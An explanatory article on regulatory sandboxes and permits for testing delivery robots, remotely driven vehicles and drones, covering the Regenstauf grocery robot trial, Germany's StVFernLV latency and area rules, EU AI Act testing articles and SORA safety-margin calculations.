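# Regulatory sandboxes for testing high-risk robots under remote human supervision

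## What a regulatory sandbox for robots is

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which an authority lets someone test a new product under supervision, for a limited time and under set conditions, sometimes relaxing rules that would otherwise hinder the test. Robot tests usually take place in public, for example with a delivery robot on a pavement, a drone over a town or a driverless shuttle in traffic. Nobody yet knows how safe the robot is there, so the authority limits where it may go, and a person is ready to intervene, beside the robot or from a distance.

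A small test of this sort began on 13 November 2026 in Regenstauf, a market town near Regensburg in Bavaria. An Induros robot from the local company Innok Robotics fetches groceries from a Rewe supermarket for the staff at Innok's headquarters. idowa's *Bayerns erster autonomer Roboter erledigt Supermarkt-Einkäufe in Regenstauf* (2026) describes a machine about the size of a ride-on mower, with a top speed of 8 km/h, which will run on about one kilometre of road for six months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *A first for Bavaria* (2026), the robot follows a pre-programmed course and slows down when its scanners detect a pedestrian or vehicle, and an Innok employee walks beside it the whole way.

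Innok had no ordinary route to approval. Spider's Web's *Robot dostawczy wyjechał na ulicę. Musieli stworzyć dla niego nowe przepisy* (2026) reported that Christian Bernreiter, the Bavarian transport minister, acknowledged that federal law offers no suitable basis for approving a delivery robot. The authorities in Regenstauf, with help from state ministries and the district office, instead used a special-use permit under Bavarian road law. The permit covers only this project and trial period, so another company with a similar robot cannot rely on it.

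Germany does regulate driverless vehicles, but it has no vehicle category that fits a machine like the Induros. Ortgiese (2025), in *Bericht aus Deutschland*, lists a 2022 regulation for motor vehicles with an autonomous driving function and a 2025 regulation for remotely driven ones. Miller & Meier Consulting's *Gesetzliche Grundlage für den kommerziellen Einsatz von autonom fahrenden (Liefer)Robotern* (2026), a lobbying entry on behalf of the robot maker Starship, makes the same complaint that, without a category, operators can run delivery robots only for testing, under a temporary exemption. Starship has an interest in describing the law this way, but its description matches the minister's. A draft memo in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Entwurf eines Memos für eine Verordnung zum skalierten Betrieb von Lieferrobotern*, proposes a federal regulation that would class the robots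 as low-speed motor vehicles with an autonomous driving function.

Whoever permits a test like this must decide where and when the robot may work, who watches it and by what means, and what result would justify wider use. In Regenstauf, the place, period and watcher are clear. If the first phase succeeds, Innok, the local authorities and the supermarket operator hope to extend the service to other parts of the town, and perhaps one day to private homes, but MoveTheNeedle.news gives no measure of success.

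It is hard to see what the measure could be. Innok counts more than 500,000 operating hours for its fleet up to October 2026, but the company built its business on industrial sites, where the site operator controls who enters and leaves. One round trip every working day for six months would add only about 250 km on the public road. Because an employee would walk beside the robot on every trip, a record without incidents would be evidence about the robot and the employee together, and rather weak evidence about the robot alone.

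### Definition and origin

*What is a regulatory sandbox in the context of HAO?*, a short entry by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) on flights in the higher airspace, defines a sandbox as an experimental framework with a time limit, defined conditions and regulatory oversight. The purpose of a sandbox is to learn, find risks and gather evidence for future rules. A company enters one to get its product out, but the authority is also supposed to gain better grounds for writing the permanent rules.

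Regulatory sandboxes began in finance. After the 2008 crisis, regulators faced both stricter expectations and a wave of new financial technology. In 2016 the UK Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). Firms that qualified could test products under supervision, with temporary relief from certain requirements. Singapore, Australia and Bahrain soon followed, and by the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes. The approach has since spread to physical products, including aircraft, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI systems. *Delivery Robot Hamburg*, a case study for the German economics ministry (BMWi), covers a pilot that put parcel robots on Hamburg's streets in September 2016. Ten years later, German operators still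 need special permission, and Blunder, Schrick and Kreutzfeldt of Hamburg University of Technology describe the country's pavement robots as confined to isolated pilot tests.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has set out how a regulator should design a sandbox. As Buscemi and colleagues summarise it, the regulator needs the legal power to grant relief from rules and should intrude no more than necessary. It should involve consumers and civil society as well as companies, partly to keep the companies from capturing the process. Before the sandbox starts, it should decide the entry and exit criteria, the safeguards and how data will be collected. It should also use what it learns to inform the rules.

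The Regenstauf test partly meets this standard. The permit has a legal basis, and passers-by can see the safeguards. Officials also plan to observe for six months how the robot copes outside the factory grounds, according to Spider's Web. Exit criteria do not appear in the launch coverage. Regulatory capture may also be a concern. Tobias Gotthardt, the state secretary for economic affairs who launched the test, had earlier visited the company to discuss how regulation could support its robots in public spaces, according to Innok Robotics' *High-ranking visitor to Innok*. Such a visit is not improper, but a ministry that promotes an industry is not the ideal judge of whether that industry's test succeeded. Legally, the Regenstauf test is an exemption permit, and it will work as a sandbox to the extent that the authorities collect evidence and use it.

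### Permits, tracks, pilots and product approval

An exemption permit is an individual permission to depart from named rules. It can allow a test that belongs to no wider scheme and that the authority has no duty to learn from. Swiss law set fairly demanding conditions for such permits. The Innovation Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence's *Autonomous Systems*, a guide for manufacturers that predates the latest revision of Swiss road traffic law, lists what the federal government required before it exempted a pilot test. The test had to produce new knowledge. The applicant had to explain which legal provisions the test could not meet and what would compensate for each, and the remaining risk had to be reasonable and proportionate. The compensation requirement is the most important of these, because the applicant has to write down, for example, that nobody sits at the wheel and that someone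 with a stop button walks behind instead.

German authorities also use individual permits for larger vehicles. EVMagz reported that the Federal Motor Transport Authority allowed the company Holon to test its driverless shuttle on federal, state and district roads nationwide until the end of 2026, but not on motorways and only with a safety driver.

On a closed test track, engineers choose who is present, so a robot that makes a mistake should hit a dummy rather than a stranger. Traffic law may not apply there either. Under the Swiss rules, a company could run its robot on a private road or a fenced meadow without a road permit, but pavements, forest trails and ski slopes counted as public roads if people used them for traffic. An autonomous machine that had to cross a public path between two sports grounds therefore needed a human to steer it across or a trailer to carry it. According to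 MoveTheNeedle.news, manufacturers face the same obstacle when their factory and warehouse stand on opposite sides of a street, which helps explain why a maker of factory robots would attempt a supermarket run.

A company runs a commercial pilot, by contrast, to find out whether a service works in daily business. REWE Group's *REWE and LOXO test highly automated delivery vehicle in Bochum* (2025) announced a pilot of about six months in which a specially equipped VW ID. Buzz delivers customers' grocery orders with a safety driver aboard. The company decides what to test in such a pilot and may keep the results to itself unless a permit requires it to report them. A single delivery trip may be part of both a commercial pilot and a regulator's test.

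Ordinary product approval applies to a design rather than a place. The manufacturer assesses the risks of its machine, shows that it meets the applicable safety requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and may then sell as many copies as it likes, though a road vehicle also needs separate authorisation. A sandbox does not give the manufacturer this right to sell. In the AI Act's version, as Buscemi and colleagues explain, the authority gives guidance, the provider stays liable for any harm, and the report at the end can support a later audit but does not replace the conformity assessment. A robot with certified components can still need special permission. According to Hannover Messe's *Regenstauf robots play it safe* (2026), Innok's robots carry laser scanners that are certified for the protection of people and work independently of the navigation sensors. Innok still needed its special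 permit.

### What makes a robot high-risk

A robot is high-risk, in the plain sense of the word, if it can injure people who never agreed to take part in the test. In a financial sandbox, by contrast, customers sign up to try a new payment app, and the firm can usually refund a loss. A pedestrian who meets the Induros has not agreed to the test and could suffer an injury, such as a broken hip, that a refund cannot undo.

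A robot's weight affects how dangerous it is. The newest Induros can tow up to 1.3 tonnes, according to the maker's announcement for the Hannover Messe trade fair. An office lunch delivery is far lighter, and Innok may be using an older model in Regenstauf. But even a light robot carrying a few kilograms of shopping can cause harm by tripping an elderly person or stopping in front of a cyclist.

The legal meaning of "high-risk" varies by country. In the EU's AI Act, it is one of four risk classes and carries duties on data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness. The Swiss guide instead classifies robots by whether they are machines under product safety law, whether they are motor vehicles, and whether they enter public spaces. In Germany, it has been hard to fit delivery robots into any vehicle category. A robot may therefore endanger passers-by without being legally "high-risk",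 and its maker may face quite different duties in different countries.

### Who watches the robot

Remote supervision covers three jobs, which differ in how much the remote person does. In remote driving, that person steers and brakes the machine in real time, as when an operator at a desk with a wheel and screens brings a stranded shuttle to the kerb. Remote driving is very sensitive to latency, the delay before the operator sees an event plus the delay before the operator's command takes effect. With half a second of latency, a robot at 8 km/h travels about 1.1 metres before it responds, and a car at 50 km/h about 7 metres. According to the Swiss guide, the law did not quite rule out remote driving, provided the driver could react to danger "without delay". Every radio link has some delay, so in practice the question is how much a regulator will accept at a given speed.

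In remote assistance, the robot controls its own motion, and a person elsewhere responds to its requests for information or approves a manoeuvre. A delivery robot blocked by scaffolding on the pavement might send a picture, wait for an assistant to approve a detour, and then drive it by itself. The robot could end up in traffic if the assistant approves an unsafe detour, while a slow reply only delays it.

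Remote monitoring is the least demanding role for the supervisor, who watches the robot's state and can stop it or send help. An employee with ten robots on a map might notice that one has not moved for five minutes and dispatch a colleague. The savings come from having one person supervise several robots, and an official of the Swiss Federal Roads Office, quoted in the guide, thought it conceivable that one operator could monitor several vehicles at the same time. To protect privacy, the guide recommends cameras too coarse to show a recognisable face, with exceptions where necessary, but a supervisor who has to judge whether a child has noticed the robot would want a sharper picture.

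An on-site safety operator is in, on or beside the robot and can take over or stop it at once. Examples are the safety driver in Bochum and the employee who walks with the Induros. If Innok later replaced that employee with someone at a screen, it would be widening the test. Widening means any step towards more area, hours, speed or machines, fewer supervisors, or a general right to operate. The route on the permit would be the same, but the supervisor would see only what the cameras show and could act only as fast as the connection allows.

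### Operating area and safe stop

The operating area, which engineers call the operational design domain, is the set of places, hours, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the robot may work. In Regenstauf it includes one fixed route and a speed of at most 8 km/h. A grocery robot trial in Hamburg expanded its hours between rounds. At first the robots carried up to 14 kg and delivered from Monday to Friday between 11:00 and 15:00, according to REWE Group. Weber's *REWE delivery bots enter the next round in Hamburg* gives about 10,000 households for the next round, in another district, with delivery from Monday to Saturday between 8:00 and 21:00. The weekly window grew from 20 hours to 78, including hours that are dark for much of the year. Weber writes that the earlier phase had ended successfully, but this is the retailer's assessment of its own test.

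A safe stop, which technical standards call a "minimal risk condition", is the state a robot enters by itself when it cannot continue or loses its connection. A pavement robot that loses its mobile signal might brake, switch on its warning lights and wait for someone to fetch it. When the Induros slows for a pedestrian, that is not a safe stop, because it then continues its trip. How safe a stop is depends on where it happens. A robot that would be a nuisance at the edge of a wide pavement is a hazard on a level crossing, so the choice of route partly determines how safe a stop can be.

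## How permits limit a test in place, time and number

A permit turns choices about route, speed and supervision into conditions that an authority can enforce. The wording of permits and regulations is good evidence of which risks regulators try to limit, but it cannot show whether the limits work. Germany's most detailed example is a regulation from the Bundesministerium für Verkehr (transport ministry), the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (StVFernLV, 2025). Since December 2025 it has let companies drive vehicles remotely on public roads. It covers cars, buses and lorries, not delivery robots like the Induros in Regenstauf, but it contains most of the limits that a robot permit might need.

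### The controls and the risks they address

A limit on the **area** keeps the robot where someone has checked the crossings, kerbs and mobile coverage. Before approving an area under the StVFernLV, the authority must consult the local traffic authority and the body that maintains the roads. For driverless vehicles, Germany's Road Traffic Act defines the operating area by location, as a stretch of public road space. The definition doesn't cover weather or hours, so limits on those must come from the vehicle's approval or from extra conditions in the permit.

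A fixed route is a stricter limit than an area. The company can walk the whole route beforehand and decide where the robot could stop safely, as Innok could on its one kilometre of road. However, a clean record on one street is only weak evidence of how the robot would perform on another.

Limits on hours mostly control who else is on the street. The first Hamburg grocery robots, for example, worked from 11:00 to 15:00, which avoided the dark and most of the morning school run. Weather limits address problems with sensors and grip. Snow can hide a kerb from a camera, and ice lengthens the braking distance. These limits are harder to apply than limits on hours because the weather may change during a trip, so the permit has to state whether the robot should then turn back or wait where it is.

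Speed affects both the chance of a collision and its severity. Braking distance and kinetic energy grow with the square of the speed, so a robot at 4 km/h has a quarter of the energy it has at 8 km/h. Load adds energy too. At 8 km/h, an Induros's maximum trailer load of 1.3 tonnes would have about as much kinetic energy as an 80 kg cyclist at 32 km/h. The cargo itself can also be dangerous, and the StVFernLV bans remotely driven vehicles from carrying dangerous goods. An authority can forbid carrying passengers or any goods for a time, which exposes fewer people while the system is new.

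A cap on the **number of machines** limits how much harm a shared fault can do before someone notices it. If a software error makes one robot misjudge a glass door, it will probably make fifty copies do the same. The cap doesn't reduce the risk of a single trip, and it slows the collection of evidence. Under the StVFernLV, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves each vehicle individually, but a company can cover identical vehicles in one application if it states how many there are.

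The German regulation also controls which version of the system may be tested. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must report any change to the remote driving system, and the vehicle may not return to public roads until the Federal Motor Transport Authority agrees. Otherwise, an update could make the vehicle different from the one the authority assessed. The rule may leave a company that updates its software every week waiting for much of its test.

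An **expiry date** limits how long an unnoticed fault can cause harm. It also means the company must justify extending the test, whereas under a permanent permit the authority would have to justify stopping it. **Insurance** protects victims when a small company could not pay them, though it does not prevent accidents. The liability policy for a remotely driven vehicle must also cover the remote driver.

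**Reporting** addresses the risk that only the company knows what went wrong. Its effectiveness depends on which events must be reported. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, which include death and serious harm to health or property. A robot that stops ten centimetres from a toddler has caused none of these, although an engineer would want to know about it. The StVFernLV instead requires the keeper to store operating data and give it to an authority on request.

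**Suspension** deals with a danger that has come to light. It must require less proof than final withdrawal, because otherwise it would come too late. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can suspend a vehicle's permit while it investigates whether there are grounds to revoke it, and the vehicle must stay off the road in the meantime.

### Separate approval of vehicle and area in Germany

A company that wants to drive a vehicle remotely in Germany needs two approvals from different authorities. The Federal Motor Transport Authority assesses the vehicle together with its control station and radio link. An authority designated by the federal state then assesses the area and checks that the company has enough qualified remote drivers. Both approvals must be in place before the vehicle can be registered, and the registration is valid only in the approved area. If the area approval lapses, the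 keeper must take the vehicle out of service.

The division makes sense because the same vehicle may be safe on an industrial estate and unsafe in a medieval town centre. A company that moves to a second town can keep its vehicle permit and needs only a new area approval, and the town does not have to judge the brakes or the encryption. One weakness is that neither authority examines the whole test. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr tried to address this by requiring each authority to tell the other immediately when it suspends or revokes an approval.

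Both authorities can add conditions at any time, including after approval. To start cautiously, the state authority might, for example, approve an area in spring but require a safety driver on board for a certain period. It can then drop the condition in autumn if the record is good, or bring it back after an incident. The terms on which the company operates can therefore change at short notice, and the area approval does not entitle it to a road that stays open or unchanged.

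Unusually, the regulation requires the keeper, once it has a vehicle permit, to have the operation evaluated in a scientifically independent research project. The researchers must examine the effects on road safety, traffic flow and the remote driver, and whether the regulation's own requirements are appropriate. The keeper submits interim reports every year and a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration. If the keeper stops the research, the Federal Motor Transport Authority must revoke the permit.

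The evaluation clause sets no accident rate or other threshold for success, and the company whose vehicle is under study has to organise the study. Each keeper also evaluates its own operation, which may produce a dozen small reports that use different methods. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can give universities and public research bodies access to the non-personal operating data, so they could in principle pool the results.

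The authority must revoke a permit on several grounds, including an unapproved change to the system, a breached condition, false information and driving outside the approved area. DSLV's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften* (2024), a comment from the German freight forwarders' association, objected to one ground for revocation in the draft regulation. It argued that every vehicle would always meet the condition, since even a parked car poses some danger to life and limb. The authority would then have no discretion and would have to withdraw each permit as soon as it had issued it.

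The final text only partly addresses this objection. A state authority must revoke an area approval if the danger to people exceeds the general risk from ordinary traffic in that area, so it has a baseline for comparison. The clause on the vehicle permit still requires revocation if a danger to life or limb "cannot be ruled out", a standard that no vehicle could meet if it were applied literally. The Federal Motor Transport Authority will presumably apply it proportionately, but companies can hardly rely on that.

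The regulation expires at the end of 30 November 2030, five years after it took effect. The final title drops the word for "testing" that appeared in the 2024 draft, but the expiry date and the evaluation duty keep the regulation close to a sandbox. The reporting deadlines fit poorly with the expiry date. The final report on a vehicle registered on the first possible day is due only in December 2028, which leaves the ministry two years to draft a successor. The final report on a vehicle registered after November 2027 would be due after the regulation expires. The ministry will therefore probably have to base most of its decisions about the successor on interim reports.

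Individual exemptions under the older vehicle licensing rules remain possible until 31 December 2026. After that the StVFernLV takes precedence for remotely driven vehicles.

### From sandbox plan to exit report under the AI Act

The StVFernLV regulates one technology in one country, whereas the EU's AI Act addresses the same problem by regulating the software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the Act's rules on testing in July 2026. Every member state must now have at least one national AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, though two or more states may share one. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up consolidated version of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the original deadline was a year earlier.

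A company applies to enter a sandbox under Articles 57 and 58. The Commission must set detailed rules under which the authority answers applications within three months and small firms take part for free. The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. If the company wants to test its system on real streets or patients, the plan must also include a real-world testing plan that specifies the area, the people affected, the period and the monitoring.

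During the test, the authority gives guidance and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If it finds a significant risk, the company has to reduce it. If no effective reduction is possible, the authority can suspend the test or end it permanently. The company remains liable for damage, but it faces no administrative fines for breaching the AI Act as long as it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the supervision. A robot company would therefore want the road traffic authority to take part from the beginning.

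The Act sets no maximum length for a sandbox. The period must suit the complexity and scale of the project, and the authority can extend it. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and what it learned. Certification bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account" and use it to speed up the conformity assessment within reason. This wording leans towards approval, but an exit report may also describe failures, such as repeated collisions, and a certifier would presumably take those into account too.

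Other towns may never see the report, because the authority can publish it only if the company agrees. Even the Commission needs the company's consent to read it. National authorities must still publish yearly reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents and lessons from their sandboxes. The more detail these include, the more useful they will be to a town considering the same robot.

### Real-world testing outside a sandbox

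Article 60 offers a quicker route by letting a company test a high-risk AI system in real conditions without joining a sandbox. The company submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and registers the test in an EU database. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat both the plan and the test as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. This is perhaps tolerable for software that sorts job applications, but it would be a weak safeguard for a machine that can break bones, because an overworked authority could let the deadline pass without reviewing the plan.

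The test may last six months. The company can extend it by another six without a second approval if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why it needs the time. Qualified people must oversee the system throughout. The authority can inspect without warning, on site or remotely. After a serious incident, the company must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. If neither works, it must end the test and recall the system.

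People who take part in the test must first give informed consent under Article 61. The company must tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and what inconvenience to expect. It must also date and document their consent and give them a copy. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and demand the deletion of their data. Article 60 also requires that someone can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. This condition is sensible for a program that recommends refusing a loan, but makes little sense for a robot because nobody can reverse a collision.

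The 2026 amendment widened Article 60, which had covered only the uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement. The article now also covers AI in products under Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices, so a maker of surgical robots can use it alongside the existing rules for clinical trials. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new testing provisions became applicable on 2 August 2026.

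### Which rules reach a robot that counts as machinery

Most delivery and inspection robots are machinery under EU law. The amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already listed the laws on road vehicles, farm vehicles and drones. This changes which regulatory route a robot can take.

The first step is to establish whether the robot contains high-risk AI. For products, the AI must be a safety component or the product itself, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Under the amended Article 6, software counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only convenience or efficiency. A program that recognises pedestrians would therefore count, while one that picks the shortest way to the supermarket would not. Innok's robots use separate laser scanners to protect people, so it is arguable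 whether their AI is a safety component.

Very little of the AI Act applies directly to a robot that is machinery and uses high-risk AI. Article 60 does not apply, and Articles 57 and 58 on sandboxes apply only to the extent that machinery legislation has incorporated the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The Commission has to add those requirements through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A member state could open its national sandbox on time in August 2027 and still have no duty under the AI Act to admit a high-risk delivery robot for up to another year. On the wording of the Act, this restriction affects only high-risk systems, so a robot with less critical software could enter a sandbox sooner than the robots that most need supervision.

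The remaining route is a new Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products if they first adopt a national framework and notify the Commission. The framework must require the company and the competent authority to agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence cannot count as approval. It must also adopt most of the conditions of Article 60, including the six-month limit with a possible six-month extension, informed consent, qualified oversight, incident reports and liability. The required conditions do not include registration in the EU database or the reversibility of decisions.

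EU lawmakers evidently expected friction between authorities. States that adopt a framework must make their authorities cooperate and remove practical obstacles, including procedural ones that block access to public infrastructure. But Article 60a does not by itself give a robot the right to use a pavement. A company in Innok's position would probably still need a permit under road law, in addition to meeting the AI Act's requirements for the test.

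### Consent and the passer-by

Informed consent comes from medical research, where a doctor can speak to each patient before the trial. It works well for surgical robots but not for robots tested on a street. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, and neither Article 60 nor Article 61 has a rule for bystanders.

Lawmakers can hardly have meant to treat everyone near the robot as a subject, though the law could be read that strictly. They created a special article for testing vehicles and machines, and the strict reading would make public tests impossible. If the Regenstauf robot met twenty people on each of 125 trips, Innok would have to document up to 2,500 consents. An employee would have to stop each person before the robot came near, and anyone who refused could halt the delivery.

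The looser reading, which seems more likely, counts only people with a role in the test as subjects, such as the customer who opens the lid or the shop assistant who loads the groceries. Their consent is easy to get. But passers-by, who did not choose the risk, then have no right under these articles to refuse. The special protection for participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability also does not cover a blind pedestrian on the same pavement.

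Because consent cannot protect people in the street, other safeguards have to. Signs along the route and a telephone number on the robot let people find out what it is, and a second pavement across the road lets them avoid it. Data protection law applies to the cameras regardless of the test. Above all, the authority decides on the public's behalf whether the remaining risk is acceptable, much as it does when it licenses a building site beside a footpath. This decision is a defensible substitute for consent only if the authority consults the people who use the street, which the AI Act does not require. A town could still consult them, for instance by inviting associations of blind and elderly residents to walk the route with the robot before the test begins.

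### The Council recommendation of December 2026

Many robots fall between the AI Act and national road law, so each member state's general sandbox rules matter. The Council of the EU adopted a recommendation on these rules on 4 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported that it sets out minimum elements for a common framework and covers temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Under the recommendation, member states should define who may take part, who is liable and how a product can reach the market after the test. They should also have procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. The recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing results.

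The newspaper describes the exit strategy as a plan for putting the product on the market. A regulator also needs agreement in advance on what result would keep the product off the market. The procedures for ending a failed experiment partly meet this need, but they do not define failure.

The recommendation, which the Commission proposed on 9 September 2026 together with the European Innovation Act, is not binding. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, concedes that the proposal looks like modest coordination but sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below. If he is right, it will have its effect when ministries copy its list of clauses into their own laws. For robots, the most useful part may be the encouragement of cross-border sandboxes, because a company that has tested in Bavaria currently has to start again a few kilometres away in Austria.

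### Calculating a spatial limit

None of these texts explains how far from people the edge of a test area should be. Drone regulators have a method for this, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. European operators use it to apply for permission for flights that are too risky for the general rules. It sets the limit by starting with the planned flight area and adding margins around it.

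The innermost space is the flight geography, where the drone flies when all goes to plan. The contingency volume lies around and above it. A drone that strays into this space is behaving abnormally but is still under control, and the crew or the autopilot must bring it back or land it. The ground risk buffer lies beyond the contingency volume and is a strip of ground on which the drone might fall if it goes completely out of control. To rate the risk on the ground, the operator considers how many people are in the buffer as well as beneath the flight. A buffer that includes a school playground can therefore make an otherwise low-risk flight much harder to approve.

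Take a delivery drone with several rotors that flies at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and at most 80 m above the ground. Suppose that it needs one second to react after crossing the edge of its flight geography. The width of the contingency volume is then the sum of three distances:

- 7 m for errors in the satellite position, the steering and the map;
- 15 m for the reaction time, since the drone covers 15 m/s × 1 s before it starts to brake;
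- 20 m for braking. A drone that tilts back by 30° slows down at about 5.7 m/s², and the braking distance is v²/2a = 15²/(2 × 5.7).

That makes 42 m. The drone may also climb by mistake. If it climbs at 45° during the one-second reaction time, it gains 10.6 m. If it then converts all its speed into height, it gains another v²/2g, or 11.5 m. With 3 m for altimeter error, the top of the contingency volume is about 105 m above the ground.

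A simple starting rule in SORA makes the ground risk buffer as wide as the drone's maximum flying height, in this case 105 m. The rule is cautious for a drone that falls freely. A fall from 105 m takes about 4.6 seconds, in which a drone with a forward speed of 15 m/s would travel about 69 m, or somewhat less with air resistance. But a drone descending by parachute at 5 m/s would stay in the air for 21 seconds, and a wind of 8 m/s would carry it 168 m, beyond the edge of the buffer. An operator who uses a parachute to soften the impact therefore needs a wider buffer.

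Without a parachute, the margin on each side of the flight geography is 42 + 105 = 147 m. If the operator can keep everybody off a strip of land 400 m wide, the drone may use only the middle 106 m. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumptions | Contingency volume, width | Ground risk buffer | Margin on each side | Left for flying in a 400 m strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
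| 15 m/s, 80 m high, 1 s reaction | 42 m | 105 m | 147 m | 106 m |
| Speed reduced to 10 m/s | 26 m | 95 m | 121 m | 158 m |
| Height reduced to 40 m | 42 m | 65 m | 107 m | 186 m |
| Reaction time of 4 s | 87 m | 137 m | 224 m | none |

Flying lower helps more than flying slower in this example, because height determines most of the buffer. The last row matters most for remote supervision. An autopilot may react within a second, but a person who has to notice an alarm, understand it and press a button could easily need four. Meanwhile, the drone travels further sideways and may climb further, which also enlarges the buffer. An operator who relies on a human reaction would have no room left to fly in this strip.

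The figures are accurate only if the assumptions hold. A gust during braking or a heavier parcel would lengthen the distances, so the authority has to ask for test flights that show the drone stops as the formula predicts. The calculation still has an advantage over a line drawn by eye on a map, because an applicant who wants a larger flying area has to show which of the numbers has improved.

### How geofencing enforces the limit and how it fails

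A geofence is a boundary stored in the drone's software. The autopilot checks the drone's position against it several times a second and reacts when the drone crosses it. In the example above, the operator would set one boundary at the edge of the flight geography, where the drone brakes and turns back, and another at the outer edge of the contingency volume, where the system cuts the motors. Setting the first boundary at the outer edge of the contingency volume would be a serious mistake, because the drone needs 35 m to react and brake and would stop over the buffer.

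The fence can fail even when the software works as designed. Tall buildings reflect satellite signals, and an attacker can jam or imitate them. The drone may then hover above a car park outside the fence while its software places it inside. A person can also enter the wrong coordinates or forget to load the fence for a new site.

The autopilot can also fail, and if the same computer enforces the boundary, both functions are lost at once. Operators can guard against this with a separate termination system that has its own battery, processor and radio link. The two systems must also not rely on the same inputs, because two receivers that use the same satellites will both calculate a wrong position from a false signal. For flights next to crowded areas, SORA therefore requires stronger evidence that the drone will stay inside its limits.

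Ground robots are easier to contain in one respect, because they can usually just brake if they cross their boundary, but they need far more precise positioning. A position error of 3 m matters little to a drone with a 42 m contingency volume, but it puts a robot on a 2 m wide pavement in the road. Satellite positioning alone is not accurate enough to keep a robot on the pavement, so the robot also has to compare what its cameras or laser scanners detect with a stored map. A remote supervisor is only a partial backup. If the map on the supervisor's screen uses the position reported by the robot, it will still show the robot on the pavement, and only the live camera picture can reveal the error.

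## What the rules require of remote supervision

When a company replaces the person beside a robot with a remote supervisor, the authority has to decide how much video delay to allow, who may supervise the robot, and what the robot must do if the video cuts out. Germany's regulation on remotely driven vehicles, the StVFernLV, covers these points in detail. Rules for vehicles and robots that steer themselves require less of the supervisor and set almost no numerical requirements.

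### The 0.2-second limit on latency

The StVFernLV limits the sum of two delays to 0.2 seconds. The picture delay runs from when the camera records an image until the screen shows it completely. The command delay runs from when the wheel or pedal in the control room sends a signal until the signal reaches the vehicle's steering or brakes. The driver's reaction time does not count toward the limit.

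If latency rises above 0.2 seconds, the driver may continue but has to slow down. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr tied the reduction to the distance that the vehicle travels "blind", before the driver can influence it. That distance may be no longer than it was at 0.2 seconds, which gives a simple formula:

adapted speed = speed × 0.2 s / latency

In the regulation's example, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers 2.78 m during a latency of 0.2 seconds. If latency rises to 0.25 seconds, the vehicle must slow to 50 × 0.2 / 0.25 = 40 km/h to cover no more than the same distance. On a residential street, a vehicle at 30 km/h covers 1.67 m in 0.2 seconds. If latency doubles to 0.4 seconds, it must slow to 30 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 15 km/h.

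A further clause makes the rule much stricter than the formula alone. If latency is still too high when the vehicle reaches the adapted speed, the system calculates a new limit from that lower speed. At a constant latency of 0.25 seconds, the limit falls from 50 km/h to 40, then to 32, 25.6 and 20.5, and after ten rounds it is about 5 km/h. Read literally, the regulation allows a short spike in latency, but it doesn't allow a vehicle to keep driving at a moderate speed over a permanently slow link. Its table of examples gives only the first round, so a company could easily miss this.

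Steering is probably the better reason for such a large reduction in speed, because a driver who sees the edge of the lane late also corrects late. Braking distance alone would hardly justify it. Suppose the driver reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, the vehicle stops in 30.4 m with 0.2 seconds of latency and in 31.1 m with 0.25 seconds, which is only 0.7 m more. Slowing to 40 km/h shortens the stopping distance to 22.7 m, even with 0.25 seconds of latency.

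The German insurers' association GDV used this argument against the 2024 draft. It considered a latency of 0.2 seconds too high because a vehicle at 80 km/h travels 4.4 m in that time, too far to keep safely in lane. It wanted to limit the first generation of vehicles to 50 km/h and allow 70 or 80 km/h only in a second stage. The final regulation keeps the 0.2 seconds and allows 80 km/h from the start. The formula does not address GDV's objection, because it sets no absolute limit on the blind distance. Keeping that distance to 2.78 m at 80 km/h would require a latency of 0.125 seconds.

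The control room must show the driver the current latency, the vehicle's path and its estimated stopping distance, and must signal when latency exceeds 0.2 seconds. The driver then brakes. This avoids sudden automatic braking in front of a lorry, but the driver's braking command has to travel over the same slow link.

An authority could use the formula in a pavement robot's permit. With half a second of latency, a robot travelling at 8 km/h would have to slow to 3.2 km/h, which is slower than most people walk.

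### What happens when the connection fails

The vehicle must detect by itself when it has lost a data link it needs for remote driving. It must then stop in the safest place it can reach, without endangering other road users. The same applies if a system relevant to driving fails. At the edge of the approved area, the remote driver may stop the vehicle instead.

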